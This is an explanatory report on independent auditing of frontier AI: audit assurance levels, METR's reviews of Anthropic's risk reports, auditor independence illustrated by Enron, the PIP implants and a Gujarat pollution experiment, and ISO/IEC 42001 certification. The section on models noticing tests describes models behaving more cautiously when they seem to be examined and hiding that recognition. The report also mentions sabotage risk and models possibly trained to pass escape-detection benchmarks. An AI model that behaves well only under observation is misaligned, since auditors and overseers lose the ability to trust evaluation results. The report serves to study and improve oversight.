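AI auditors often report on a system that its developer is still changing, whereas financial auditors report on a year that has ended. Even a small change, such as adding a tool, relaxing a filter or sending some users to a different model, can make a finding obsolete. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse or drop to a lower assurance level when one of them changes materially.

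They would check fast-changing things more often than slow-changing ones. Auditors might review a company's safety culture once or twice a year, look again after each major release or serious incident, and monitor the model's everyday behaviour automatically. Outsiders have begun to build tools for this monitoring. One project, stampr-AI, checks whether the model behind a company's interface still has the same statistical "fingerprint".

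Deciding which changes are material is harder. An audit that lapsed with every update would soon expire, but one that lapsed only when the model was replaced would still stand after a company removed its filters. Accountants have conventions about how large an error must be to matter, but AI auditors have not agreed on how large a change in a model's abilities should trigger a new assessment.

One alternative is to say in advance which later models a conclusion covers. Anthropic did this in 2025 when it argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low but not negligible, and that this would hold for future models within a specified range. It then had outsiders review the argument, as described in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models. The method saves work, but somebody still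 has to check that each new model falls within the range.

### What outside assessors did in 2025 and 2026

Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review among the first AAL-1 audits, though three of the paper's authors work at METR. Several other organisations assess frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Apollo Research, known for its work on deceptive behaviour in AI systems, has had access to unreleased models in pilots with developers. Companies differ in how much they disclose about such work, and as of January 2026, Google DeepMind often mentioned outside assessors without naming them.

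METR's published accounts of its work show how much the terms can vary, even with one developer. In September 2026, METR assessed how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, with ten business days of access to the model, including its visible reasoning (METR, 2026). METR ran a few tests but relied mainly on Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. The agreement was unpaid. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Under the AAL scheme, this is close to AAL-1 because most of the evidence came from the company.

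METR (2026) had used 38 of its hardest software tasks to look for an upper limit on what the previous model, Mythos 5, could do, but the model did too well for the tasks to reveal one. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on how earlier models had improved and partly on additional evidence from Anthropic. METR had to assess the successor less than three months later.

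METR has also reviewed the reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that the section on the risks of AI automating research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and people answer such surveys unreliably. Some of the evidence was not public, and METR disclosed in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not examined whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

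METR's review of Anthropic's next report, from August 2026, shows why the private version matters. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone with only the public report could not have noticed that Anthropic was less certain in private. The review came out in November, nearly four months after the date of the models it described.

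In the most extensive of these assessments, METR examined how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to its unreleased models.

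This assessment resembles AAL-2 more than AAL-1 in its duration, interviews and internal records, so the "peak of current practice" rose within a year. But METR was answering one research question and did not audit the company's safety and security as a whole.

Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers speed up. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table showing which important evidence the evaluators could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they cannot judge whether it supports the conclusions.

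Such arrangements are becoming closer. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team now has "employee-like access" and will publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Anthropic keeps the right to redact some sensitive findings, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that it cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

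Two critics interviewed in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* doubt that this is enough. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks a company that reserves the right to hold things back has already failed on safety. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question". Some redaction is hard to avoid, since a full account of how to bypass a model's safeguards would help criminals. But Anthropic's stated reason for the November redactions was competition between developers, and a neutral referee would be better able than the company to judge how much redaction that justifies. Brundage and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to arbitration.

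### When the model notices the test

Even with better access, a failed search for a dangerous ability does not prove that the model lacks it, and METR's difficulty with Mythos 5 shows how hard it is to set an upper limit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns reviewers of safety arguments not to treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence that there is no danger.

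Models may also behave differently when they appear to be under examination. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who the user claimed to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously and reason longer when the user claimed to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models no longer do this visibly, and that the field does not really know how to solve the problem.

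A small average effect would hardly matter for the retailer's impact ratio, but it matters much more when an auditor is looking for rare and serious misbehaviour, because a model that behaves well only under test would pass. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it has no sign that anyone is watching. Steinhardt replies that reviewing random conversations does not reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors could do both and also look inside the model, but they would still have to tell readers that good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than it seems.

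In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and a developer may have trained its model, even unintentionally, to do well on the benchmarks that are supposed to detect this. Companies also rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to show that they are true or false. Without such claims and methods, an assessor can still offer a useful, informed judgment, but the word "audit" may lead readers to expect more. Cotra's preferred remedy is to publish more of the evidence, so that standards can develop and other researchers can dispute the assessor's judgment.

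The objection is strongest for predictions about loss of control. Auditors can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised, or whether the model on sale is the one they examined. A report that separated these findings from the assessor's judgment about future risk would address part of Cotra's concern.

### Do audits become a public-relations seal?

In 2022 the law professor Ellen Goodman and the policy researcher Julia Trehu warned of "audit washing", by analogy with companies that exaggerate how green they are. If nobody defines what an audit must contain, a company can commission an undemanding one and advertise the result. The retailer could do this by having its auditor test only the jobs for which the tool treats men and women alike, and every figure in the report would still be accurate. Goodman and Trehu considered a bad audit worse than useless, because companies can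 use it to excuse the harm it was supposed to prevent.

In 2024, Birhane, Steed and colleagues found that few AI audits lead to anyone being held to account. Kim and colleagues, who cite this work, attribute the result partly to auditors focusing on what models produce and neglecting the organisations around them. For example, an auditor may show that a tool disadvantages women without learning who knew about it or who could have stopped it.

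One reply is that a precise report is harder to misuse. If the retailer's auditor has to state her scope, her degree of assurance and what the company refused to show her, a journalist can see that the audit covered only the convenient jobs. Kim and colleagues also suggest studying whether regularly publishing assurance reports would put pressure on companies through their reputations and customers. This depends on somebody reading the reports and not just seeing the badge on the company's website.

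Another reply is that audits can do good even when nobody is punished. The developers who repaired their models after government tests made those models safer, whether or not the public heard about it. This is a fair defence of testing, but it does not address Birhane and her colleagues' question about accountability. Private repairs can make it harder to hold developers accountable if outsiders never learn what was wrong.

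METR's verdict on the February risk report is better evidence against the charge of audit washing, because METR depended on Anthropic for access and still said publicly that the company's argument was inadequate. But this is one case, and Anthropic is unusually willing to invite such reviews. METR also could not make the company change anything. A critical report has consequences only if a regulator, customer or court acts on it.

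## Independence: who chooses and pays the auditor

A company that commissions an audit usually picks the auditor, negotiates the fee and decides whom to hire next time. Even an unpaid assessor can depend on the company it judges. METR charged nothing for assessing Claude Mythos 5.1, but it needed Anthropic's permission to access the model.

### Why leniency pays

Suppose two firms offer to audit the retailer's hiring tool. One traces records back to the original files and has failed several tools, while the other rarely fails any. A fail could embarrass the retailer or help somebody sue it, so the retailer has a reason to hire the lenient firm. If it hires the strict firm and gets a fail, it can switch next year, and the strict firm loses the fee. A false pass mainly harms rejected applicants, who have no say in the contract. The lenient firm can also charge less, because an auditor who knows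 the result in advance can skip most of the work.

Suppose the retailer pays the auditor $40,000 a year and would normally stay for five years, so the contract is worth $200,000. If a fail makes the retailer 50 percentage points more likely to leave at once, an honest fail costs the auditor $100,000 on average. If a false pass has a 2 per cent chance of being discovered, the penalty would have to exceed $5 million to outweigh that loss. With a 20 per cent chance, the penalty would have to exceed $500,000.

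Most auditors don't make this calculation so coldly. Some would be honest whatever they were paid, and others may drift towards the client's view without noticing. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites psychological research suggesting that people deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial.

Reputation, liability, professional discipline and repeat checks can all discourage auditors from giving a false pass. Reputation helps if the people who rely on the reports also choose the auditor, but if the auditee chooses, a reputation for leniency may be worth more to the auditor than one for rigor. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the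 company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

Liability makes the auditor pay for harm if the victims find out and can prove their case. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the trade associations that opposed a California bill on AI auditors wanted auditors to face legal and reputational consequences for misconduct and negligence. The committee proposed that in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under the state's standards should be relevant but not conclusive evidence. This proposal would stop a developer from using a passed audit as a complete defence, but it doesn't settle what the auditor owes the victim.

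Professional discipline can end an auditor's career, but the disciplinary body first has to learn that the auditor passed a system that should have failed. Repeat checks make it more likely that someone will discover this, so the other three deterrents partly depend on repeat checks.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world when it audited Enron, an American energy company that hid debts and inflated its profits. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting experts, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained, and Andersen took him off its Enron work.

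Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. The following year a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and the firm stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury had received faulty instructions, but by then the firm had collapsed.

Andersen had a valuable reputation to protect, and Enron supplied only about 0.6 per cent of its worldwide revenue of roughly $9.3 billion. But Enron was a very important client for the partner in charge and his Houston office. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. Enron was far below that threshold for Andersen as a whole, so the test would not have flagged it.

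Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act made a committee of the company's board, rather than its managers, responsible for hiring the auditor, and barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also required lead partners to rotate every five years and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to supervise the profession. Three former heads of the US financial regulator also wanted companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not require it. The audited company still pays its auditor. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

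### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with a silicone gel that it had not declared. EU law required it to have its quality system checked by a notified body, an outside organisation designated for the purpose. The case summary *Schmitt v TUV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* records that the manufacturer appointed this body itself. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier. The fraud came to light in March 2010.

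The certifier TÜV Rheinland says in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that PIP gave its auditors extensive false paperwork and hid all traces of the unauthorised gel. It adds that its job was to verify procedures, not to test implants. French criminal courts found that TÜV was a victim of the fraud. But according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), an appeal court ruled in 2021 that TÜV should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between the gel PIP had bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it had made.

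These rulings concern carelessness rather than a wish to please PIP, so the case is weaker evidence about conflicts of interest than Enron is. Still, when a client can replace its certifier, the certifier has little to gain from making an awkward comparison that no rule requires.

The PIP case also shows how slowly liability works. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to inspect unannounced, examine devices or read business records, though it had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. In 2018 France's highest court found TÜV at fault for failing to review PIP's raw-material records, as Jones Day's *French Supreme Court* (2019) explains. In 2021 the appeal court awarded each plaintiff €3,000. In 2023 the highest court overturned all or part of several appeal rulings and sent the dispute to another court. *Product Liability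 and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) reports that it ruled twice in 2024 that the certifier could be liable for not carrying out inspections that might have exposed the defect.

Fourteen years after the discovery, judges were still working out what the certifier had owed to patients. Even so, other certifiers face a real legal threat. CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* warns that both distributors and patients may sue them, and that a manufacturer's fraud may not be a defence if a thorough inspection could have uncovered it.

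### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test what happens when auditees neither choose nor pay their auditors. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator. The rules looked strict. A firm could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, its teams had to renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could disqualify it for inaccurate reports.

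Among plants that reported the price of their audit, the average was about 24,000 rupees ($480). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules and left 240 under the old ones. Each plant in the first group had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, pay also depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per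 audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the legal limit, and 73 per cent as between 75 and 100 per cent of it. In the colleges' readings, 59 per cent were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

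Under the new rules, that share was 23 percentage points lower, a drop of about 80 per cent. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still placed 39 per cent of particle readings just below the limit, while 14 per cent of the colleges' readings fell there. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported compliance 18 percentage points less often under the new ones, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the improvement.

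About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the estimated reduction. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers had reason to think those readings were genuine.

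The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. These plants had the most to fear from the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit. It did so in under 10 per cent of cases where they found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit.

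The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay had an effect of its own. They argue that each change depends on the others. If plants could still choose their auditors, central payment would not stop them from shopping for a lenient one, and the auditor's wish to be rehired would work against the repeat checks. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid too little, the fee would not cover the measurements. The researchers estimate the cost at about $1,300 per plant and, much more tentatively, the benefits at $7,300.

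Gujarat extended the reform across the state in 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that software now assigns auditors at random and plants pay a fixed price. India's 2025 national audit rules also require random selection and bar auditors with financial, family or earlier consulting ties to a project, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India still needs a pooled fund so that companies don't pay their auditors directly.

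### How much of this applies to AI?

The old system in Gujarat had rotation, certification and the threat of disqualification, all of which people also propose for AI auditors, but more than a quarter of its readings were false. Such rules are unlikely to improve AI audits much if nobody checks the auditors' work and the auditee can still replace them.

Repeat checks would suit some AI audits better than others. In Gujarat, the colleges measured the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same methods as the auditors. A second auditor could likewise recalculate the retailer's impact ratio from the same records and should get the same number. But Cotra says nobody has a settled way to measure loss of control, so if two teams disagreed, nothing would show which was right. Paying the first team to match the second might only encourage both to give the conventional answer.

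Duflo and colleagues mention a different kind of check, proposed by the economist David Rahman, in which whoever commissions the monitoring secretly changes something to see whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could, for example, have a developer plant a known fault in a test version of a model. This would show whether auditors find and report planted faults, even without an agreed scale for measuring danger. Real faults may be harder to find, though.

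The small number of frontier developers is another obstacle. In Gujarat, 34 to 42 audit firms took part each year, and their thousands of readings were enough to show which firms were inaccurate. An accuracy score based on two or three AI audits would mostly reflect luck. Auditors also need far longer to understand an AI company than to measure emissions from a chimney. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where getting to know a client takes a lot of work.

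The effect on pollution may be the hardest part to reproduce in AI auditing. The dirtiest plants cleaned up because a regulator received accurate reports and punished those plants. An AI developer that faces no penalty for an unfavorable report has less reason to change.

### Remedies and their weaknesses

Proposals for AI range from disclosing a conflict to removing it:

| Remedy | Main cost | How it can fail |
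|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of financial ties | Paperwork | Readers can't tell how far a tie affected the verdict |
| Cooling-off periods between working for a developer and auditing it, or the reverse | Recent insiders, who know the systems best, must wait | An auditor may still hope for a job once the period ends |
| Ban on selling advice to auditees | Auditors lose income and auditees lose a source of help | The auditor still needs the audit fee |
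| Pooled fund | A levy and somebody to manage it | Auditees that still choose their auditor can shop for leniency |
| Assignment by a regulator | Auditors spend time on unfamiliar systems | Too few auditors, or a regulator with favourites |
| Payment by insurers | Higher premiums | Insurers care mainly about losses they cover |
| Payment by government | Public money | Budget cuts and political pressure |

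The first three measures leave the auditee in charge of hiring. Disclosure takes little effort and is worth having, but readers learn little from it when every available auditor has the same conflict. A ban on selling advice would have removed about half of what Enron paid Andersen, but Andersen would still have received a $25 million audit fee.

Brundage and colleagues call for payment models that end auditors' direct dependence on the auditee, with progress by the end of 2026. They consider payment by insurers or regulators especially promising. An insurer that must cover damage wants an accurate estimate of the risk, but it has less reason to care about harm above the policy's limit or outside its terms. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work; the Gujarat experiment is one of the few tests.

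Government assessors don't need to win clients, but they can fail in other ways. Gujarat turned to private auditors because its High Court thought state inspections were not working.

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed that the US government fund evaluators or arrange a pooled fund. It also warned of "evaluator shopping" and suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. This is close to the Gujarat model, and it comes from a company that would itself be audited. But the framework offers random assignment only as an option. Its basic requirement, that each developer engage at least one qualified evaluator, leaves the choice with the developer.

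None of the payment reforms addresses assessors' dependence on developers for access. Developers take part in most evaluations voluntarily, so Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may soften their findings to keep their access to future models. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, also finds this tension worrying, but says Redwood could survive losing its official relationships with developers because it depends little on them. That gives it more freedom to criticise, but an outsider without access can check less. A legal right of access would protect assessors better than a pooled fund alone, because a developer could not punish a critical report by shutting them out.

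### Would strict rules leave enough auditors?

Brundage and colleagues estimate that the organisations dedicated to assessing frontier AI safety employ only a few hundred people full time. Many other experts own shares in the companies they would audit, and former employees of private companies often can't sell theirs at short notice. Excluding everyone with shares or a recent job at a developer could leave auditors who are independent but don't understand the systems.

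Limits on the share of revenue that can come from one client create a similar problem for audit firms. If a firm's only clients were five frontier developers that paid equal fees, each would provide 20 per cent of its income, well over the usual benchmarks. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher for frontier AI, or that firms could take on other work.

Among individuals, Brundage and colleagues would apply the strictest conflict-of-interest rules to lead auditors, who could not directly own shares in the company under audit. Other team members would have to disclose any shares they held. Someone who had recently left a developer could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question. The risk is that the lead auditor becomes a front for an expert with a conflict of interest who does the real work. Brundage and colleagues reply that this could happen under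 any conflict rules, and that lead auditors should perhaps have to sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing.

The shortage of experts is an objection mainly to rules about auditors' shareholdings and past jobs. Paying auditors from a pooled fund or letting a regulator choose among them excludes nobody, so it makes sense to make those changes first and be more flexible about careers. Random assignment still needs at least two competent candidates without serious conflicts, and for some specialised risks there may be only one.

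## Competence, accreditation and the supply of auditors

Assigning auditors at random does not help if most of the candidates are incompetent. A retailer that uses a hiring tool is badly placed to judge their competence, because a company that could tell a good test of the tool from a poor one might not need an auditor. Buyers of certified timber or food have a similar problem, so they rely on a chain of organisations that check one another. AI firms have recently begun to join this chain.

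### The chain behind a certificate

Suppose the company that sells the hiring tool advertises a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. A private certifier audits the company and issues the certificate. An accreditor, such as UKAS in Britain, checks the certifier, partly by watching its auditors at work. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which co-publishes the standard, does not inspect companies or issue certificates.

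Accreditors also check one another. IAF (2026), the international forum for accreditors of certifiers, describes these peer evaluations, which follow a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17011. Accreditors that pass can join an arrangement to recognise each other's work, so a retailer in Leeds does not have to investigate a certifier in Milan. UKAS's *Transition to the Global ACI MRA Mark* says that a new body, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, took over the two existing arrangements on 1 January 2026. It had admitted 103 full members by then, according to ILAC's *A short History of the Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*.

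IAF recognised certificates as "equally reliable" when the certifiers worked to the same rules, but as "equivalent" only when the certified companies also met the same standard. The vendor's quality management certificate may be as reliable as its AI certificate, but it doesn't show that the vendor meets the AI standard.

The chain also repeats some of the conflicts of interest that affect auditors. Certifiers pay their accreditor. On its page *ISO/IEC 42001*, ANAB, the main American accreditor, refers applicants to a fee schedule. A certifier can also hold accreditation from several countries at once, and peer evaluation is supposed to stop accreditors from competing on leniency. Accreditors' checks are less strict than the unannounced repeat readings in Gujarat, because an auditor who knows that an assessor is watching will probably take more care than usual.

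### What ISO/IEC 42006 demands of certifiers

When ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, accreditors had only general rules for the firms that would certify companies to it. ISO (2025) added AI-specific rules in July 2025 with ISO/IEC 42006. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) describes how Canada's accreditor used a draft before ISO/IEC 42006 was published to accredit its first certifier, MHM Advisory, and then began moving the firm to the final text.

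NABCB, India's accreditor, reproduces the new clauses in a checklist for applicants, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). Each auditor needs a university-level education, four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. Auditors also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience of at least ten days or three audits of management systems. Members of a team can pool some of their knowledge, since few people understand machine learning, law and the client's industry equally well. If there are signs of serious harm to people, the team must be able to trace them to the part of the management system that failed.

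The lead auditor should have taken part in at least three AI management audits under somebody who had already conducted three. Hardly anyone could meet that condition when the standard was new, so until 2027 three audits of information security management can take the place of the AI audits. This is a sensible way to start a profession, but some early AI certificates may depend on lead auditors whose experience is mostly in another field.

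Independence rules bar a certifier from advising its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. They also bar it from doing those clients' internal audits, even if it calls them "assessments". The certifier may point out an opportunity for improvement but not recommend a specific solution. Koshiyama and colleagues envisaged an auditor who recommends repairs and then declares the system sound. An auditor who worked that way could not certify anyone under these rules.

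Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client is withholding anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier cannot do an adequate audit without that material, the audit has to wait until the client grants access. This gives certifiers a reason to insist on access, but they also decide what counts as adequate and would lose the fee if the audit did not go ahead.

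The certificate must state that it does not authorise the holder to label products, so the vendor cannot present its hiring tool as certified. Readers may still assume that the certificate covers the product. In an article for the think tank CEPA, Anda Bologa lists Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the holders. Bologa calls the certificate AI's "first global trust mark" but acknowledges that it does not certify their products.

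ISO/IEC 42006 also sets requirements for people who audit management systems, which is a different skill from testing models. The audit team has to know about bias in AI, but its members could meet the experience requirements without having calculated an impact ratio. Canada's accreditor ran a pilot that reviewed AI products separately from the organisations behind them. Sartoretto reports that the accreditor concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 needs a sector-specific companion scheme in riskier settings, with testable criteria and rules for sampling, as forestry and food safety already have. NABCB (2026), by contrast, decided not to divide its accreditation by sector.

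### How many certifiers are there?

At least ten certifiers are accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, and the total is probably higher. BSI (2026) is accredited by the British, Dutch and American accreditors. LRQA is accredited by UKAS, as is ISOQAR, according to Manufacturing Chemist (2026). DEKRA (2025), DQS (2026), Perry Johnson Registrars and ControlCase have announced accreditation by ANAB. The other three are MHM Advisory in Canada, the American firm Aprio, and A Good Certification Group. In July, O'Bannon (2026) reported Aprio's accreditation in *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*. IT Brief Australia says A Good Certification Group is accredited by the body for Australia and New Zealand.

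More certifiers are seeking accreditation. In September 2025 UKAS had seven close to accreditation and another twelve with applications in progress. ANAB opened its programme in January 2024, and ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management Systems* reported 15 applications and enormous demand. Accreditation can take a long time. ControlCase applied at the end of March 2025, according to ANAB's public list of applicants, and was accredited more than 16 months later.

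For comparison, Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* counted 1.6 million valid accredited certificates for ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. That edition of the annual survey was the first to cover ISO/IEC 42001.

A company can also buy a certificate from a firm that no accreditor has examined. Jose Costa of MHM Advisory told Sartoretto that these certificates are cheap and come with no independent check on the certifier. He sells accredited certification, so he has a commercial interest in saying this, but he is right that a certificate from an unknown firm gives the retailer very little assurance. British buyers can use UKAS's CertCheck service to find accredited certifiers.

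### Britain's plan for an assurance profession

The British AI assurance market was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024 and employed some 12,500 people. The UK government thinks it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035, which would require growth of roughly 30 per cent a year. The forecast assumes that Britain removes the barriers to adopting AI, so it describes what success might look like rather than what will probably happen.

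The government's roadmap cites an economic analysis for its market estimates but does not explain how they were made. It also counts 161 "UK-based assurance firms" without reconciling this with its headline figure of 524 companies. The larger count may include foreign companies, or consultancies that do a little assurance alongside other work. Neither number measures how many people could competently audit the retailer's hiring tool, and the government was much less optimistic about the supply of such people.

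The first problem the roadmap identified was the quality of AI assurance. Standards were still developing, and none of the existing qualifications came from an organisation with UKAS accreditation. The roadmap also cited a World Privacy Forum report which found that as many as 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

The second barrier was a lack of skills. Research with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found that auditors have to understand a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Assurance firms were training their own staff because outside courses were expensive and of little practical use. The remaining barriers were access to information and the pace of AI development. Independent firms seldom see how developers build new systems, which makes it hard to design tests for those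 systems, and investors have little incentive to pay for the research. The government promised an £11 million innovation fund, with a first round due to open in spring 2026.

It considered three ways to raise quality:

| Option | Attraction | Why the government hesitated |
|---|---|---|
| Certify or register individual professionals | Employers and clients can see who is qualified; newcomers get a career path | Needs courses and qualifications that hardly exist, and the profession's boundaries are unclear |
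| Certify a process, such as a bias audit | Clients get a more consistent service | Slow, expensive and hard to update; services are often bespoke |
| Accredit assurance firms | Gives firms a recognised mark of credibility, including abroad | Few standards to accredit against, and firms do very different work |

The government took its evidence on cost from cybersecurity, where Common Criteria certification took an average of six months to a year and many companies opted out because of the price. It chose to start with individuals. A consortium would spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information auditors need. Certification or registration would come later, perhaps beginning with auditors, whose work is relatively mature.

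The government's reasons for this choice are not entirely consistent. It feared that certifying bias audits would imply a consensus on methods that does not exist, but certifying bias auditors raises the same problem, because an examiner has to decide which methods they should know. Starting with ethics and skills only postpones this problem. A code of ethics can at least require auditors to disclose conflicts of interest and admit what they do not know, because neither depends on agreed methods.

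Accreditation has since moved ahead, although the government thought it would have limited effect in the near term. UKAS granted BSI its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 within months of the roadmap. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* reports that the pilot is over and that ordinary staff now handle applications. British buyers can therefore choose among accredited certifiers of AI management systems, but there is still no equivalent accreditation for the people who test the models.

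### License people, accredit firms or keep a register?

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, asked 15 people who worked in assurance, model evaluation, standards or training what an assurance profession would need (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025, *Going pro?*). The interviewees agreed that professionals need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but disagreed about how much of each they need and who should award certificates. Some welcomed standards as a guide to what an audit should cover, while others found that standards restricted their work in practice.

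One recommendation is modular certification, with separate tracks for different specialisms. An auditor of bank lending and an auditor of social media would complete the same core and then take different exams. This fits the work better than one general licence, but every track needs examiners who know the subject, and they would come from the same small pool as the auditors.

Individual auditors can already get some forms of certification. TRECCERT, for example, has ANAB accreditation for its ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor programme. A licence required by law would go further. It could make one person answerable for an audit, and a regulator could withdraw it to stop her from practising at another firm. But a qualified auditor can still do poor work if her employer gives her two days for a two-week job.

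Accrediting the firm deals better with that problem, because an accreditor can look at staffing, training records, complaints and insurance. Firm accreditation also favours large firms. ISO/IEC 42006 requires a certifier to have insurance or an equivalent in proportion to its clients' turnover, which a two-person firm auditing a multinational might struggle to afford.

A public register is the cheapest of the three routes. Anyone could join by disclosing information such as their methods, clients and sources of income, which the public could look up. California legislators have drawn up a registry for AI auditors. Registration does not test competence, since a careless auditor can fill in the form honestly. Some firms will also advertise their entry as if it were official approval. But registration leaves a record that journalists, clients and regulators can search when something goes wrong.

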